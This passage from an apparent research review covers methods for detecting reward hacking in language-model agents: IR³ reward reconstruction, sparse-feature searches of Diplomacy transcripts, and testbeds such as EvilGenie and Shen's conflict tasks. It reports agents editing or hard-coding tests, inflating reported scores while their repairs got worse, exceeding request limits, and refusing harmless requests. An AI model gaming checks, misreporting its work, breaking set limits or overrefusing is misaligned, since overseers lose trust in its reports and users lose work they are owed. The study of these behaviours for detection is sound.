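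Lopez-Miguel and colleagues list several related methods. Trace2Chain and ProbGuard also fit Markov chains to agents' runs, but they need the states to be defined in advance. ExpeL and Trace2Skill record lessons from past runs in ordinary language to guide later agents. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach that scores each rule and adds the highest-scoring ones to the agent's prompt. Such rules steer an agent, so they don't necessarily describe what it would do without them.

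### Recovering the reward behind a change in behaviour

Developers often train a language model with a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconstruct that reward by comparing the language model before and after this training. The method needs answers from both versions but not the original reward.

Write π₀ for the model before training and π_E for the model after it. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from π₀. If it finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the probability of an answer becomes

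π_E(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(R/β) / Z,

where R is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that became more common must therefore have had a high reward. Suppose β is 1, and training raised the probability of one answer from 2% to 8% and lowered that of another from 2% to 1%. The difference between their rewards is log 4 − log ½, or about 2.1.

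Calculating Z would require adding up every possible answer. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a new network, the reconstructed reward, to solve a puzzle. It sees one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, all to the same prompt, and has to pick out the first. The probability that it chooses answer i is

e^Rᵢ / (e^R₀ + e^R₁ + ⋯ + e^R₄),

in which Z cancels out. If the network gives the trained model's answer a score of 2 and the others 0, it chooses correctly with a probability of 65%. Training raises this probability over about 50,000 prompts.

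The reconstructed reward is itself a neural network, so the next step is to make it readable. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Because the last step of the reward network is a weighted sum, its score also becomes a sum:

R ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + ⋯ + c,

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and ωᵢ is a fixed weight. For any one answer, most of the terms are zero. A language model then describes selected features in words, based on the passages that activate them most.

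To find the features responsible for a hack, Beigi and colleagues collect answers that they already know to be hacked. They calculate each feature's average contribution to the reward on these answers, H̄ᵢ, and compare it with the feature's usual contribution μᵢ and spread σᵢ:

Hᵢ = (H̄ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

The method flags a feature if H̄ᵢ is positive and Hᵢ is above 2. Suppose "adds caveats" usually contributes 0.10, with a spread of 0.05, but contributes 0.25 on hacked answers. Its index Hᵢ is (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 3, so the method flags it. If "answers the question" usually contributes 0.8, with a spread of 0.3, and contributes 0.9 on hacked answers, its index is only 0.33. Comparing each feature with its usual contribution keeps the method from flagging features that contribute heavily to all answers.

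### What IR³ detects

Beigi and colleagues first tested the reconstruction on models trained with five known reward models. Rankings of answers by the true and reconstructed rewards correlated at 0.81 to 0.89, with an average of about 0.86. The paper's abstract gives the highest figure, 0.89. The two rewards also shared 89% to 93% of the answers in their top tenth, which matters because hacked answers are likely to be there.

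They then tried to detect three kinds of hack. The table shows the probability that a hacked answer scores higher than a normal one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Hack | Proxy reward as the score | Simple heuristic | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test with a known true reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Needlessly long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

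The paper also claims a precision of over 90%, but it is unclear whether this refers to the features that the method identifies, as in the abstract, or to hacked outputs, as in the introduction. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all thresholds, was only 0.78 to 0.84. A precision above 90% may be possible with a strict threshold, but the method would then miss more hacks.

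An intervention provides stronger evidence that the flagged features matter. When the researchers retrained the language model with a penalty on those features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%, so the model had not simply become more permissive.

IR³ produces a score for answers, as the reward trees did, rather than a policy that chooses them, so it is not rule extraction in the strict sense. The hacks it found, long answers and excessive refusals, were already well known. The diagnosis needs about 100 to 500 hacked examples, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated hacks. It can still add detail to a known hack. The 22 features it flagged for long answers fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists.

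The equation for π_E also implies that IR³ can reveal only what training changed. If the original model already used an exploit and training left its frequency unchanged, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the exploit gets no special reward. As with any reward inferred from behaviour, many other rewards could also explain the change.

The tests also cover a narrow range of hacks. Wang and colleagues distinguish exploits of surface features, such as length, from exploits of the environment, such as rewriting tests. Long answers and refusals exploit surface features, while most cheating by coding agents exploits the environment.

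Developers who are willing to change the reward model don't need to reconstruct it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features. A feature for calculations and programming, for example, has a small positive weight. This approach resembles training a decision tree directly instead of extracting it from a network. But the larger of the paper's two models has about 65,000 features and uses up to 192 of them for each score, so a person can't read it as they would a short rule list.

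Wilhelm and colleagues use sparse features only for detection. They trained one copy of a language model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell the two apart by their internal activity. The classifier also worked on copies trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Like IR³, it must be trained on known hacks, and it outputs a probability rather than a rule.

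### Duplicate messages in Diplomacy

Sparse features can also help people search transcripts without knowing what to look for. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. The model received 1 point for each supply centre gained and 0.02 for each message sent during a movement phase, so 50 of these messages earned as much as gaining a centre.

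The researchers examined the internal activity of a different language model, Gemma 3, as it read the transcripts, rather than that of the trained model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down Gemma's activity into about 262,000 possible features, then looked for features that became more or less common in the agent's text as training went on. A language model described the most promising ones and grouped those with similar descriptions.

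One feature corresponded to sending duplicate messages. Yan and colleagues say they were not surprised, since the agent was rewarded for each message. While investigating by hand, they noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. They confirmed both trends by using regular expressions to count text patterns. The two behaviours became more common at around the same time, late in training. The researchers conclude that the rewarded habit had spread to a similar, unrewarded action. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one training run.

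The method is not rule extraction, because a feature that marks duplicate messages does not give the conditions under which the agent sends them. It only partly succeeded at finding an unknown hack. The search found the duplicate messages without any examples of the hack, which IR³ could not have done. But anyone who read the reward formula could have suspected them, and a script that counted repeated messages would have found them. The diary entries were unexpected, but they earned no reward, so they are not a reward hack.

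Yan and colleagues also compared this run with one that stopped improving. Starting at step 6 of training, the two runs differed in a feature linked to the command for ending a phase. Their rewards diverged three steps later. The failing agent had not learned to use the command properly.

### Rules in plain language

The same study turned its findings into short statements about how the agent changed, such as "adopts the persona of Napoleon" or "asks questions to gather strategic intelligence". The statements came from single features, groups of features, or a language model that read summaries of the games. They resemble extracted rules because new text can confirm or contradict their predictions.

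To test each statement, the researchers took one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and asked a language model which came later. They asked once with the statement and once without it. They then repeated the test with 32 people on a selection of the statements. Three developers of the training environment had separately judged whether each statement would be worth exploring further.

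| Source of the statement | Developers' ratings that were positive | Significantly helped a language model | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of games | 90% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 | – |
| Groups of features | 85% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |

The developers gave the highest ratings to the statements that helped least. The ratings of Pong programs had a similar problem, because a policy could look clear without helping anyone find its fault. Some statements made people less accurate. One about negotiating in foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, partly because several excerpts contained no such negotiation.

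The result for groups of features is probably too favourable. In this test, one excerpt in each pair came from text where the relevant feature was active, so the statement usually had something to apply to. A statement about rare behaviour could therefore pass the test and still be no help with most transcripts. The evidence for the other two sources is also weaker than it appears from the counts, since none of the six examples printed for them is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

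Yan and colleagues also gave ten of the statements to an untrained model as advice. Its average score over ten games was 43.65, compared with 38.20 without the advice. The statements therefore helped the model play, but the experiment can't show which of the ten mattered. It also measured the game score, so a statement describing how to exploit that score could have looked like good advice.

These statements describe how an agent changed during training, so they are not rule extraction in the strict sense either. An extracted policy gives an action for each situation. A rule such as "if the tests fail twice, the agent edits the tests" would be more useful to an auditor, who could check it by running the agent on new tasks where the tests fail twice. The result for Fable 5.2 is close to this, because peralice changed one condition, the line about a benchmark, and measured the effect on the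 cheating rate.

### Testbeds with known hacks

To find out whether any of these methods can detect reward hacking, researchers need agents whose hacks they can check. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, builds tasks in which at least one way of breaking a stated rule pays more than every permitted strategy. A task qualifies only if

best permitted reward ≤ U < reward of a known violation,

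where U is a proven upper limit. The agent must also be able to complete the task without breaking the rule. Suppose an agent may make ten requests to an outside service and can earn at most 10 points with them. If 14 requests earn 14 points and the service does not block the extra four, the task has a certified conflict.

Shen trained a small language model on these tasks with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, conflicts made up only 25% of the training mixture, but after 128 updates the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts on a task with limited requests. In another task, the model had to repair software and publish a report on it. Its reported score rose close to the maximum while its repairs got worse.

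Only the second result is clearly reward hacking. The extra requests produced real work, so whether they count as reward hacking depends on whether the designer cares about the limit. Subtracting a fixed penalty λ for any violation makes the best permitted strategy optimal if λ is larger than the reward gap between that strategy and the best one that violates the limit, which is 4 points in the example above. Training with such a penalty reduced violations, but only partly in models that had already learned to commit them.

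These tasks suit rule extraction unusually well because the environment records named quantities, such as the number of requests used and the software version a report describes. A tree could use these as inputs and might contain a rule such as "if the limit is reached and jobs remain, send another request". Researchers could then check the environment's records to see how often the agent follows that rule. Shen's tasks also come in pairs that differ only in what the agent is allowed to do, so researchers could test whether the rule correctly predicts the effect of a stricter limit.

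An even simpler option is the text version of AI Safety Gridworlds in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026). The original small grid tasks tested ordinary reinforcement learning agents for problems such as reward hacking. A researcher could ask the language model for its move in every square and fit a tree to the answers, much as TREPAN queried its networks. That would be rule extraction in the strict sense, though on tasks far simpler than those that coding agents do.

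Programming tasks are more realistic. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides an environment in which an agent can hard-code the answers to tests or edit the test files. It detects hacks with hidden tests, a check for edited files, and a language model as a judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. To be useful here, extracted rules would have to reveal something this judge misses or explain a hack it has caught. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers longer tasks with tool use, on which 13 models had exploit rates between 0% and 13.9%.

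A testbed should also separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, that researchers trained on examples of exploits and tested on 13 new types. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, both found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. Rules fitted only to the runs with the instruction would make the two models look alike.
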